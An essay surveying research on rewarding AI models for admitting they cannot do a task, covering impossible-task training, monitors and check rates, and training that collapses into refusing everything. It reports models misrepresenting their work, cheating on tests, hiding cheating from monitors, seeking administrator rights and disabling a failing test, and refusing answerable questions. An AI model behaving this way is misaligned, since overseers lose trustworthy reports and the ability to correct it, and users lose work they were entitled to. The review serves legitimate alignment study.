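Many exams deduct marks for wrong answers to discourage guessing. Akyol, Key and Krishna (2022), in *Hit or Miss?*, studied the Turkish university entrance exam and found that the penalty makes scores considerably more accurate but lowers the expected scores of cautious students. Women and high-ability students were more risk averse, though the effect on scores was small. According to VoxEU, this is because the groups it compares answer once their best option has a 26% or a 27% chance of being right, and few questions fall between those thresholds. With a penalty of 0.25, answering raises the expected score once that chance exceeds 20%, so both groups skip some questions they would be better off answering.

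Other evidence is less reassuring. *Gender Differences in Multiple-choice Questions And the Risk of Losing Points* (2023), a study of an economics course in Finland, found that women skipped more questions than men with similar earlier results, and lost points by doing so. The University of Sussex's *Guessing and Gender Bias in Multiple-Choice Quizzes with Negative Marking* (2024) suggests that attitudes to risk matter most when all the options look about equally likely. It recommends including at least one option that anyone with basic knowledge can rule out.

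Jeff Erickson used a closer parallel to the abstention credit in an algorithms course at the University of Illinois, where he gave 25% of a problem's marks for writing "I don't know". Under the 2019 homework rules, this applied to any required homework or exam problem if the student wrote nothing else. Under the 2018 exam rules, a readable, correct solution would always earn more than 25%, even if it wasn't the best one.

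Erickson ended the policy in spring 2020, after 20 years. He writes in the University of Illinois' *Meta-Policies* that he still thinks an honest admission shows more mastery than a completely wrong answer. But students who lacked confidence took the 25% credit for "I don't know" when they could have earned more by trying, and others spent energy guessing whether a partial solution was worth more than 25%. Some struggling students wrote "I don't know" for most of the final exam, or submitted 16 of them to meet the minimum homework requirement. Erickson also mentions some evidence that the policy was unfair to women and underrepresented minorities.

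A credit of 0.25 is low enough that, with an effort cost of 0.1, it should deter only students with less than about a 13% chance of solving a problem. The policy seems to have failed mainly because students underestimated their chances, which is a reason to set the credit lower than the formula allows. The comparison between students and AI agents is limited, because training on average rewards doesn't make a model risk averse the way a nervous student is, and the published evidence suggests that agents are more often overconfident than underconfident. But an agent in training that takes the credit misses out on practice, just as a student does.

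### Stopping in the middle of an attempt

*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the credit can also represent the value of a fallback, such as passing the question to a human expert or a more capable model. If a right answer is worth 1 and the fallback is worth 0.4, a model with a 30% chance of finishing correctly should stop. Stopping also saves the computation the rest of the attempt would have used.

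*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) surveys methods that cut a model's reasoning short and have it answer from what it has written so far. Davidov and colleagues withhold the answer instead. They train a small network to estimate, from a finished model's internal activations at every token, the chance that the final answer will be right. A program stops the model as soon as that estimate falls below the credit for saying "I cannot do this."

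They prove that, with perfect estimates, this rule is never worse on average than always finishing, because it stops only when continuing is worth less than the fallback. The rule can still stop too early. Suppose the credit is 0.4 and the chance of success is currently 0.3, but a little more work will show it to be either 0.6 or 0, with equal probability. Stopping now earns 0.4. Doing the extra work, and then stopping only if the chance turns out to be 0, earns 0.5 on average, so the extra work is worthwhile if the deduction for it is less than 0.1.

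Davidov and colleagues tested the method on OlympiadBench, a set of competition-level maths problems. The table shows each method's accuracy when it declined 90% of the problems.

| Model | Accuracy when answering everything | Accuracy of the remaining answers | Same, for the best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 16% | 64% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 91% | 75% |

Per 100 problems, Qwen gave about 9 right answers and 1 wrong one and declined the rest, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong when it answered everything. If wrong answers are worth nothing, declining that often is better only if the fallback for each declined problem is worth more than 0.38 of a right answer. For Phi-3, the threshold is about 0.11. At this abstention rate, the method saved 92 to 95% as many tokens as deciding from the question alone did.

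A higher credit makes the model stop more often, and on grade-school problems the accuracy of the remaining answers rose from 92% when it declined a tenth of them to 99% when it declined nine-tenths. Davidov and colleagues state that a lower credit makes the remaining answers more accurate, but these results suggest the opposite. They also note that a fixed fallback value is a simplification, since a nearly solved problem may be worth finishing even at moderate confidence.

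A developer could also use the fallback's value as the credit in training. If the training penalty for effort matches the real cost of computation, the agent learns to stop when the user would want it to. But developers often set length penalties for other reasons, such as keeping training stable. Suppose the fallback is worth 0.5 and the computation for an attempt costs 0.01, but the training penalty is 0.1. The attempt is worth making if the chance of success is above 2%, yet the agent learns to give up below 20%. Davidov and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the credit after training, when the model can no longer learn to give up to earn it. A developer can do the same by keeping the credit low during training and using the fallback's value only to decide when to stop the finished model.

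## Checking whether the task really could not be done

So far, an agent could earn the credit for saying "I cannot do this" whether or not the claim was true. A developer who can check the claim can withhold the credit if it is false. Suppose the credit is 0.5 and the developer checks half of all claims. Giving up on a task the agent could have done then earns 0.25 on average, while a true claim still earns 0.5.

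An agent that says it cannot do a task may mean that the task is impossible for anyone, or that it is possible but too hard for this agent, and each claim needs its own check. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) give models a separate reply for each case. If a developer rewards only reports of impossible tasks, an agent gets no more reward for working hard on a possible task, failing and admitting it than for never trying.

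### Impossible tasks beside solvable twins

A model's claim that a task cannot be done is easiest to check if the developer made the task impossible on purpose. Peng and colleagues did this with logic puzzles and competition maths, and trained models on a mixture of solvable and impossible problems. To make an impossible maze, a program blocks a junction that every route to the exit passes through, then searches the maze again to confirm that no route is left. Making impossible versions of solvable problems this way takes almost no effort.

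Maths problems are harder to check, because a simple program usually can't confirm that a problem has no answer. Peng and colleagues had a model plan a contradiction and write a new problem around it, then asked another model whether the problem could be solved. If the second model missed the contradiction, they showed it the plan and asked again. The second question was leading, and they checked only the test problems by hand, so some training problems marked as impossible may have had answers.

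In training, the model received a reward of 1 for a right answer or for flagging an impossible problem, 0 for a wrong answer to a solvable problem, and −0.5 for calling a solvable problem impossible. After training, a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters flagged 87.5% of impossible problems, up from 38.8%, and solved 69.4% of solvable ones, up from 43.4%. On competition maths, it flagged only 40.4% of the impossible problems, up from 14.8%.

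A model can exploit this reward by flagging every problem of a type it can't solve as impossible. If a share $w$ of those problems really are impossible, flagging them all earns $w - 0.5(1-w)$ on average, which beats a wrong answer once $w$ is above one third. About 37% of the training mazes were impossible. After training, a smaller Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters solved none of the solvable easy mazes but flagged 95% of the impossible ones, about what it would score by calling nearly every maze impossible. It had flagged 86% before training, so the reward probably didn't create this behavior, but it did little to discourage it.

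Dropping the impossible problems and keeping the penalty doesn't work either. When Peng and colleagues tried it, the models stopped refusing altogether.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured a similar loss, which they call the hallucination tax, in training that did not penalise false refusals. They trained four open models on competition maths problems that all had answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

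They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. One of these omits the original problem's statement that a list of consecutive whole numbers starts at 1. A model with ordinary training assumed the list had 18 numbers and gave an answer, while one trained on the mixture replied "I don't know". That reply earned a reward of 1 on an unanswerable problem and 0 on any other. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

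| Test | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems declined | 8% | 85% |
| Unanswerable factual questions declined | 9% | 99% |
| Grade-school maths solved | 90% | 85% |
| 2023 American Mathematics Competitions solved | 57% | 50% |

The right share of unanswerable problems in training depends on the model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, learned almost nothing when the share was 10% but declined about 90% of unanswerable problems when it was 30%. At a 50% share, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

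The share of unanswerable problems affects how much reward a model gets by refusing. If half the problems are unanswerable, a model that declines everything averages 0.5, while one that answers everything and gets 55% of the answerable problems right averages about 0.28. If only a tenth are unanswerable, declining everything averages 0.1 and answering everything averages about 0.50. A model that can't tell the two kinds of problem apart therefore learns to refuse in the first case and to answer in the second.

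Checking the altered problems takes the most work. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote them, but Shi and colleagues had to review samples themselves, because judging whether an olympiad problem is unanswerable takes expertise. They found that 87% of o3-mini's alterations were correct, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's. A faulty alteration can leave the problem answerable, and training then rewards the model for wrongly saying "I don't know" and gives it nothing for the right answer.

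A model could also learn to recognise altered problems by their style, without looking for the flaw. Shi and colleagues tried to avoid giveaways such as a clock that shows 25:15. The improvement on factual questions suggests that the models learned something more general than the look of an altered maths problem. But all five tests with answerable questions were in maths, so the models may also have started to decline factual questions they could have answered.

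For agents, *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* makes a task impossible by taking tools away. Several agents attempt a solvable task, a program finds the tools that every successful run used, and the researchers remove them. Most of the added work is in the extra runs. The method needs a fixed list of tools, and even then it doesn't quite prove that the task is impossible, because another agent might find a way to do it without the removed tools. An agent trained on such tasks could also learn to give up whenever the list of tools looks short.

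### What OpenAI has trained on

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, on tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. OpenAI chose settings where its earlier reasoning models had been especially deceptive. Some coding tasks needed network access or hardware that the agent didn't have, or were too large to finish. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the tools or made them return error codes. In a third group, it removed something essential from the request, such as the image that a question was about.

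The table compares the trained model with o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. A reply counts as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies on coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive replies when browsing tools are broken | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive replies about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions declined (AbstentionBench) | 44% | 53% |

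These are large improvements, but GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, and OpenAI doesn't report results for a version trained without the infeasible tasks. The biggest gains also came on tests that closely resemble the training. The improvement was smaller, at 9 percentage points, on AbstentionBench, which another group designed and which covers a wider range of underspecified and unanswerable questions.

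None of the four results shows how often the model gives up on tasks it could do. A model that declined everything would avoid false claims of success and score 100% on the last row. OpenAI also doesn't give the size of the reward or the share of training tasks that were infeasible, so another developer couldn't use the results to choose those values.

After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI said it was expanding its use of graders that look at how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders can reward a model for recognising that a task is broken, asking the user to clarify it, or stopping safely if it has to. Rewarding only correct reports requires knowing which tasks are broken. That is easy if OpenAI broke them itself, but much harder for the hundreds of benchmark tasks behind the incident, because nobody knows exactly which of those are impossible. Rewarding requests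 for clarification could also lead to the problem Cursor had when Composer learned to ask questions to avoid risky edits. OpenAI has published no results for these graders.

### Asking a stronger solver

If an agent gives up and nobody knows whether the task is possible, the developer can give the task to a stronger model, or to the same model with more time. A correct solution proves that the task was possible, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it was impossible, because the task may just be very hard.

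This check requires at least one more attempt at the task, usually by a stronger, more expensive model, so on long tasks a developer can afford to check only some of the claims. Asking the stronger model whether the task is possible, without having it attempt a solution, would be cheaper, but models that are good at solving problems are often bad at detecting unsolvable ones.

*Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice when a problem written by mathematicians is flawed. Its benchmark has 340 research-level problems, plus 99 that reviewers had rejected because they contained a contradiction, lacked an assumption or had no unique answer. On the flawed problems, a model gets credit only if it points out that the problem is flawed. It gets none for an ordinary answer, or for a refusal that doesn't engage with the maths. Of the eleven models tested, GLM-5 did best on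 the flawed problems, averaging 49.5%, but it averaged only 9.6% on the research problems, where Gemini 3 Pro led with 30.4%.

Son and colleagues also gave GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, more compute per problem. The table shows the share of problems on which at least one of three attempts was right.

| Setting | Research problems solved | Flawed problems recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Medium reasoning | 18.5% | 60.6% |
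| High reasoning | 26.5% | 52.5% |
| High reasoning, five times the token limit | 29.7% | 55.6% |

The drop from 60.6% to 52.5% is only eight of the 99 flawed problems and could be chance. But there is no sign of an improvement like the one on the research problems, where the same computing raised the model's solutions from 63 to 101. Model size had a less consistent effect. Among the original Qwen3 models, recognition rose from 5% at 8 billion parameters to 28% at 32 billion, but it was only 5% for a later version with 235 billion.

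Peng and colleagues found a similar gap in Gemini 3. It solved 95% of recent problems from an American maths competition but flagged only 21% of the contradictory versions. On most of their logic puzzles, it did well at both solving the valid versions and flagging the contradictory ones. A developer should therefore count a stronger model's solution as evidence that a task can be done, but not its opinion that a maths problem has an answer.

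The second solver may cheat, as stronger models often did in ImpossibleBench to pass contradictory tests. The developer would then conclude that the task was possible and withhold the credit from an agent that truthfully said it couldn't do it. The second solver's solution therefore needs a stricter check than the original task had, such as tests that the solver can't see. An agent could also learn which kinds of task the second solver usually fails, and give up on those without trying.

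A stronger solver is also the wrong comparison for an agent that says only that it couldn't do the task itself. It is fairer to compare with the same agent's other attempts, which GRPO already generates. Suppose the agent gives up on one of eight attempts. If it has a 30% chance of success on each of the other seven, there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds and shows that the agent could do the task. At a 5% chance of success, this falls to 30%, which seems about right because the agent can't do such a task reliably.

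### Asking for evidence

A developer can also withhold the reward unless the record of the attempt supports the claim. *Knowing When to Stop* shows how to define enough evidence for coding agents. The study takes 102 solvable repair tasks and introduces one of twelve conditions, most of which are faults in the environment, such as a read-only folder. Each condition has a "blocker card", hidden from the agent, that lists what the agent must have seen and tried. If the system refuses to let the agent edit a file, for example, the agent must also have looked up who owns the file, or tried and failed to change its permissions. If a package is missing, the agent must have tried to install or download it. A program compares the card with the agent's commands and their output, without using the agent's own account.

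Honest agents would have to do little extra work under a rule like this. In runs that needed outside help, the eight models collected enough evidence 98.6% of the time, yet 33.5% of the runs continued until the budget ran out. In one case, Gemini 3.5 Flash had enough evidence by its fifth step that it couldn't edit a folder, but it then tried to gain administrator rights and disabled the failing test.

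Giving agents a tool for escalating to a human cut the share of runs that used up the budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. It also led a few agents to hand over tasks when trying again would have worked. Rewarding an escalation only if the agent has first collected evidence for it would give agents a reason not to escalate too early. However, the study uses the cards only to evaluate finished models, so nobody yet knows how agents would respond to them as a training reward.

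Writing the cards takes work. The researchers could write them because they had introduced the faults themselves. For faults that arise naturally, a person or another model would have to decide what evidence is enough, and would sometimes get it wrong.

An agent can game the rule by running the expected commands, collecting the expected errors and stopping, even if there was a solution not listed on the card. It could also cause the fault, for example by deleting a package and then reporting it missing. The developer can catch a fault the agent caused by rerunning the failing command in a fresh copy of the original environment.

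In maths, the evidence that a problem cannot be solved is the flaw in it, so the Soohak benchmark requires a model to identify that flaw. This stops the model from earning credit by declining every problem in the same words, as it could under the reward that Shi and colleagues used. But if another model judges the explanation, the model being trained may learn to invent flaws that sound plausible.

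### How many claims to check

Checking every claim of inability can push an agent back towards cheating. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, shows why with a simple mathematical model. An agent believes with probability $w$ that its task is unsolvable. It can work honestly, cheat in a way that the monitor often misses, or report that the task can't be done. The developer withholds the reward for any cheating it detects and checks a share $\sigma$ of the reports. A report found to be false earns nothing.

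| What the agent does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Works honestly | $(1-w)(1-e)$ |
| Cheats and tries to hide it | $u$ |
| Reports that the task can't be done | $a[1-\sigma(1-w)]$ |

Honest work always succeeds if the task is solvable, at an effort cost of $e$. On an unsolvable task, the agent gives up at no cost and earns nothing. Cheating pays the same whatever the agent believes, because it doesn't depend on the task being solvable. A report earns the credit $a$ unless the task is solvable and the developer checks. (Hochberg writes $r$ for this credit.)

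Take an effort cost of 0.3, an average reward of 0.6 for cheating and a credit of 0.9. Honest work beats cheating if $0.7(1-w)$ is more than 0.6, so the agent works honestly only if its belief that the task is unsolvable is below

$$w_1 = 1 - \frac{u}{1-e} = 1 - \frac{0.6}{0.7} \approx 0.14$$

Above that belief, the developer wants a report to pay more than cheating. At exactly $w_1$, a report earns $0.9(1-0.86\sigma)$, and setting this equal to 0.6 gives the balance:

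$$\sigma = \frac{a-u}{a(1-w_1)} = \frac{0.3}{0.9 \times 0.86} \approx 0.39$$

If the developer checks 39% of reports, the agent works honestly when its belief that the task is impossible is below 0.14 and reports when it is above, so cheating is never the best choice. The next table shows the results for other checking rates.

| Share of reports checked | Works honestly if $w$ is | Cheats if $w$ is | Reports if $w$ is |
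|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Never | Never | Any value |
| 30% | Below 0.07 | Never | Above 0.07 |
| 39% | Below 0.14 | Never | Above 0.14 |
| 60% | Below 0.14 | 0.14 to 0.44 | Above 0.44 |
| 100% | Below 0.14 | 0.14 to 0.67 | Above 0.67 |

If the developer checks too few reports, the agent claims that it can't do tasks it is sure it could solve. But too much checking can make an uncertain agent cheat instead of reporting honestly, because it would be penalized for an honest mistake about whether the task can be done. If the agent thinks a task is equally likely to be solvable or not and the developer checks every report, a report earns 0.45 on average and honest work earns 0.35, while cheating still earns 0.6.

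Even at the balance, an agent that puts the chance of a task being unsolvable at 15% will report it as unsolvable, and if its belief is accurate, it will be wrong 85% of the time. Changing the credit or the share of checks cannot raise the 0.14 threshold, because neither appears in the formula for $w_1$. Raising it requires making effort less burdensome or cheating less rewarding. If better monitoring cut the average reward for cheating to 0.35, the threshold would rise to 0.5.

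The developer also needs to know how much reward the agent gets from cheating, which depends on how often the monitor misses it. Suppose the developer estimates $u$ at 0.5 when it is really 0.6. Using the formula, the developer then checks 62% of reports, and the agent cheats whenever its belief is between 0.14 and 0.46.

Hochberg suggests comparing the monitor used in training with an independent one that looks for cheating in a different way. In one simulated example, the training monitor catches 10% of hidden cheating and the independent one catches 60%. After the developer starts penalising detected cheating, the share of attempts flagged by the training monitor falls from 29% to 3%, but the independent monitor still flags 18%. Given how much each monitor catches, the difference between their flag rates implies that the agent is secretly cheating on 30% of tasks. The comparison works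 only if the developer knows how good each monitor is and the agent hasn't learned to fool both.

The calculation also assumes that every check gives the right answer. If the developer checks reports with a stronger solver that can do only half of the solvable tasks, they have to check 78% of reports to get the same effect as checking 39% with a perfect solver. If the solver can do fewer than 39% of those tasks, even checking every report is not enough.

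### Whether to reward reports before penalising cheating

Training does not always find the action with the highest reward. Hochberg trained small neural networks, each with one hidden layer of eight units, to choose between the actions in the model. The networks first learned while cheating went unpunished. When the developer then introduced the penalty and the reward for reports together, 50 of 100 networks were still secretly cheating on unsolvable tasks at the end of training, although reporting would have earned more reward. All 50 networks trained with Adam, a widely used training algorithm, were also still cheating. When the developer introduced the reward for reports before the penalty, 98 of 100 networks ended up reporting.

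Hochberg's explanation is that what the network learns on one kind of task affects what it does on the other. Most of the training tasks were solvable, and on those a report gets less reward than honest work, so the network learns to report less often on every task. By the time the penalty has made open cheating no longer worthwhile, the network reports too rarely to learn that reporting would increase its reward. In support of this, only 4 of 100 runs got stuck when separate networks handled the solvable and unsolvable tasks.

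This seems to conflict with the puzzle experiments by Bottman and Oblomkov, where a guaranteed reward did less harm if it came late. But their model was still learning to solve the puzzles, while in Hochberg's simulations honest work succeeds on every solvable task from the start. A developer could apply both results by training the skill first, then rewarding reports that a task can't be done, and penalising cheating last.

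The simulations may also overstate the benefit of early rewards. They used a credit of 1, the same as for a real success, so a true report earned slightly more reward than cheating even before the penalty began. With a credit of 0.9, cheating would have earned more during that period, and the early rewards might have achieved less.

Hochberg chose the model's numbers as illustrations rather than from measurements, and nobody has tested its predictions about reports by training a language model. The paper does reanalyse 266 published training runs, but none of them rewarded reports. The model also leaves out tasks that are possible but too hard for the agent, which are probably the most common reason for an honest "I cannot do this". The 39% is therefore no guide to how many claims a real developer should check. The reason for the trade-off seems more likely to carry over, since it requires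 only that cheating is well rewarded and that the agent is sometimes unsure whether a task can be done.

### Repairing the task instead

Hochberg prefers to respond to cheating by removing the reward for it, whether or not a monitor notices. For a coding agent, the developer could make the test files read-only, score the code on tests that the agent never sees, and remove tasks that have no solution. If cheating never earns a reward, the agent has no reason to hide it, and honest work is the better choice however likely the agent thinks it is to be caught.

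Repair also allows a much smaller reward for reports, because cheating no longer earns anything. The reward could drop from 0.9 to 0.1. With the same 0.3 deducted for effort and no checks, the agent would then give up only if it thought the chance that the task was unsolvable was above about 86%. Before the repair, it gave up above 14%, even with the best choice of checks.

Some evidence from real training suggests that repairing the set of tasks helps. For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team had a model judge whether each coding task had clear instructions and whether its tests matched them. Training on the tasks that passed improved results on a broad set of coding tests without hurting performance on a standard one. The team measured how well the trained model writes code, though, not whether it cheats or admits failure.

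But a developer can repair only the flaws it knows about. If a monitor finds the flaws, the ones it can't detect remain, and an AI system can still earn reward by exploiting them to cheat. In the July incident, agents broke out through software flaws that nobody had known about.

Removing every impossible task would also leave the agent no chance to practise admitting that it can't do one. The models that Shi and colleagues trained only on answerable problems almost stopped saying "I don't know". A developer can avoid this by removing tasks that are broken by accident and adding some that it broke on purpose, since it doesn't need another model to check an agent's claim that one of those is impossible.

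## How training with a fixed abstention reward can end in refusing everything

A developer can set a reasonable credit for "I don't know", grade every answer correctly and still end up with a model that refuses everything. The answer threshold gives the choice that earns the most reward on each question, but training only makes better-rewarded attempts a little more likely at each step. If answering loses reward on average, training can stop the model from answering at all before it has learned which questions it gets right.

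### TruthRL's three fixed rewards

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the simplest ternary reward: 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. With this reward, answering beats abstaining on average only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this threshold stays the same however hard the questions are. The same threshold applies in GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. An abstention earns 0, so it beats the average whenever the group has more wrong answers than right ones. For example, a group with three wrong answers, one right answer and four abstentions averages −0.25, so abstaining becomes more likely. If three of those answers were right and one wrong, the average would be 0.25 and abstaining would become less likely.

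Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with web pages to consult. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| 1 for a right answer, −1 for anything else | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Ternary reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The ternary reward more than halved the errors and still increased the number of right answers. Compared with the two-value reward, it led to about 4 fewer right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. The model declined to answer 84.5% of the hardest questions, which almost no method got right.

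Some of this gain came from better answers rather than better abstention. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compared TruthRL with a program that withholds the untrained model's least certain answers, when both answered the same share of questions. With a good measure of uncertainty, the program chose what to decline as well as TruthRL did. The untrained model would have got about 84% of TruthRL's declined questions wrong, and about 85% of the program's. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering the other questions more accurately.

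The result also depended on the grader. Wei and colleagues normally had a language model compare each answer with the reference. When they used simple rules instead, the trained model declined about 96% of the questions and got essentially all the rest wrong. A likely reason is that simple rules reject correct answers worded differently from the reference, which lowers the average reward for answering. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the same reward often made models abstain on every question early in training.

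### Why the model stays silent

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this can happen. They treat abstaining as a first choice that the model makes at random. It answers with probability $\pi$ and otherwise abstains. If it answers, it is right with probability $p$. With an error penalty of $\lambda$ and no credit for abstaining, its average reward on the question is

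$$\pi\,[\,p-(1-p)\lambda\,]$$

Training changes $\pi$ indirectly, through a score $v$ that can be any number. The model converts the score into a probability with $\pi = 1/(1+e^{-v})$, so a score of 0 means answering half the time and a score of −5 means answering about 0.7% of the time. If $v_0$ is the starting model's score and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL anchor, the total push on $v$ is

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\big[\,p-(1-p)\lambda-\beta(v-v_0)\,\big]$$

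When answering loses reward, the reward part of the bracket is negative and pushes the score down. As the score falls below $v_0$, the anchor part becomes positive and pulls it back up. But the factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ multiplies both parts. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. Once answers are rare, the score barely moves in either direction.

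The push from the reward fades because a model that answers once in 10,000 attempts almost never gets a reward that depends on whether it was right. The anchor's pull fades too, which is more surprising because the anchor is meant to keep the model close to where it started. This happens because developers usually measure the distance from the starting model by averaging over the replies that the model in training now gives. The anchor therefore penalises replies that the starting model would rarely have given, but it does little about replies that the starting model often gave and the model in training no longer gives.

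The total penalty for refusing everything is therefore limited. If the starting model answered 88% of questions, the distance to a model that always refuses is $\ln(1/0.12)$, or about 2.1. Che and colleagues put typical anchor weights between 0.001 and 0.05, so the anchor subtracts at most about 0.1 from the average reward. A model that answers everything can easily lose more reward than that through wrong answers. Measuring the distance in the opposite direction would prevent a complete collapse, because that distance grows without limit as the share of questions answered approaches zero. Developers don't normally use that version, though. An entropy bonus, which rewards a model for keeping its output varied, fades in the same way as the usual anchor.

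Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, because a model that answers less often loses less. Che and colleagues prove that, in their mathematical model, the remaining gap to zero shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$ with training time $t$, so each halving takes about twice as long as the one before. On a chart this looks like ordinary training, with progress that is fast at first and then slower.

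### When the collapse happens

In Che and colleagues' analysis, the collapse needs three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents it:

- Answering every question loses reward on average.
- The questions share the parts of the model that decide whether to answer, so a push on one question also affects the others.
- The model chooses whether to abstain during training. (Their own remedy is to make it answer everything, train it to state its confidence, and apply the threshold only afterwards.)

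To see how the conditions work together, suppose the error penalty is 4.5, which sets the answer threshold at $4.5/5.5$, or 82%. On four-fifths of the questions, the model has a 25% chance of being right, and on the rest it has a 95% chance.

| What the model does | Average reward per question |
|---|---|
| Answers everything | −2.4 |
| Refuses everything | 0 |
| Answers only the questions it gets right 95% of the time | 0.15 |

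A model that goes from answering everything to refusing everything gets 94% of the possible improvement, and it can do that just by becoming less willing to answer any question. To get the rest, it has to learn which questions to answer. But by the time it has made most of that improvement, it rarely answers, so it has few answers left to learn from.

If every question had its own score, the model wouldn't end up refusing everything. The scores of the reliable questions would stay high while the others fell, and the model would end up close to the threshold rule. But a language model uses the same weights for every question, so losses on hard questions can also lower the scores of easy ones. In Che and colleagues' model, the signal that distinguishes the questions is bounded and can separate their scores only slowly, so a large shared drop leads to refusal on every question.

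A model whose average accuracy is below the threshold loses reward by answering everything. Che and colleagues argue that this was common even at a penalty of 1, because most models scored zero or less when AA-Omniscience launched. If those models abstain whenever their confidence is below a sharp cutoff, training them with the benchmark's scoring would at first push them towards abstaining. The best models now score far above zero on that test, but a developer can still cause the same problem by using harder questions or a larger penalty.

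A model that has collapsed into refusing everything can recover, because it still answers occasionally and training slowly shifts those answers towards the questions it gets right. Once those answers gain more reward than they lose, the model starts answering more often again. But the time this takes grows exponentially with how far the model has to shift, so the training run may well end first. In one of the simulations, with a penalty of 4.5, the best policy would have answered 47% of the questions, but the trained model answered none when it always took its more likely choice. With a penalty of 1 in the same simulation, answering everything gained more than it lost, and the model didn't collapse.

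### How group normalisation changes the penalty

The formulas above describe training without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Adding that division causes a separate problem, because when answers are rare, the size of the penalty no longer affects the updates.

Suppose the penalty is 4.5 and, in a group of eight attempts, seven abstain and one answers. If the answer is right, its advantage is about 2.6, like that of the lone admission in the earlier example. If it is wrong, it gets a reward of −4.5 and the seven abstentions get 0. The mean is then about −0.56 and the standard deviation about 1.49, so the answer's advantage is about −2.6. In a group of $G$ attempts, a lone answer gets an advantage of $+\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is right and $-\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is wrong, whatever the penalty is.

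A wrong answer therefore discourages answering exactly as much as a right one encourages it. On average, training favours answering whenever the model is right more than half the time, although the developer intended the threshold to be 82%.

| Chance of being right | Average reward for answering | Average advantage of a lone answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −2.85 | −1.06 |
| 60% | −1.20 | 0.53 |
| 75% | −0.38 | 1.32 |
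| 90% | 0.45 | 2.12 |

At 60% and 75%, the model should abstain, but training makes it answer more often. Once answers are common enough that a group contains several, the size of the penalty matters again and training pushes the answer rate back down. Che and colleagues calculate that the two effects balance when the answer rate is on the order of $1/G$, where $G$ is the group size. So for questions between the two thresholds, how often the model answers depends on the group size, which the developer probably chose for other reasons.

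A larger penalty doesn't fix this, and normalisation reduces its effect even when answers are somewhat more common. For a question with a 30% chance of success, a group of 256 and an answer rate of 5%, raising the penalty from 4.5 to 50 strengthens the push towards abstaining by only 12%. Without the division used in normalisation, the same change would make the push about twelve times as strong.

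Bottman and Oblomkov find a similar shift in their puzzle experiments, where models chose between a sure reward and one that required a valid certificate. One model produced a valid certificate in 77% of its attempts, so trying for one should be worthwhile only if the reward for it is at least about 1.3 times the sure reward. They calculate that dividing by the standard deviation would lower this threshold to 1.0. They left the division out of their training.

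The direct evidence for the shift is limited. Che and colleagues trained a decision rule with four adjustable numbers on top of a frozen language model. When answers were rare, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 all had the same effect, as predicted. They didn't test the shift by training a whole model with normalisation. *Strong yet Controllable* offers a hint from full training. It retrained TruthRL with abstention credits of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which should move the threshold from 25% to 75%, but coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings. Normalisation could explain some of that, although the models usually answered too often overall for the rare-answer calculation to apply directly.

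Removing the division restores the intended threshold but doesn't prevent the collapse. Discarding the groups in which every attempt earned the same reward and sampling new ones doesn't help either. If the model answers once in 1,000 attempts, 99.2% of groups of eight contain only abstentions. Discarding them makes each training step more effective but requires many more attempts per step. For the same number of attempts, the reward pushes the model just as far in the same direction.

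### The collapse in real language models

Che and colleagues tested their theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, using short factual questions and a penalty of 4.5. They chose the training mixture to meet the theory's conditions: 80% were questions the model got right 15% to 35% of the time, and 20% were questions it got right at least 90% of the time. The model's first token had to be a symbol for either answering or refusing, so the researchers could read the exact probability of an answer. They trained the whole model and didn't divide by the standard deviation, so normalisation can't explain the results.

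They then measured the probability of answering on 500 reliable questions that they had kept out of training. The table gives the median.

| Run | Start | Step 10 | Step 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, three runs | 1.000 | At most 0.008 | At most 0.00002 |
| 1.5B control, three runs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 7B model, one run | 0.56 | Collapsed | 1.0 |
| 7B control, one run | 0.56 | 0.93 | 1.0 |

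The small model stopped answering almost entirely within ten steps. But when the researchers forced it to answer, it still got 94 to 97% of these questions right, well above the 82% threshold.

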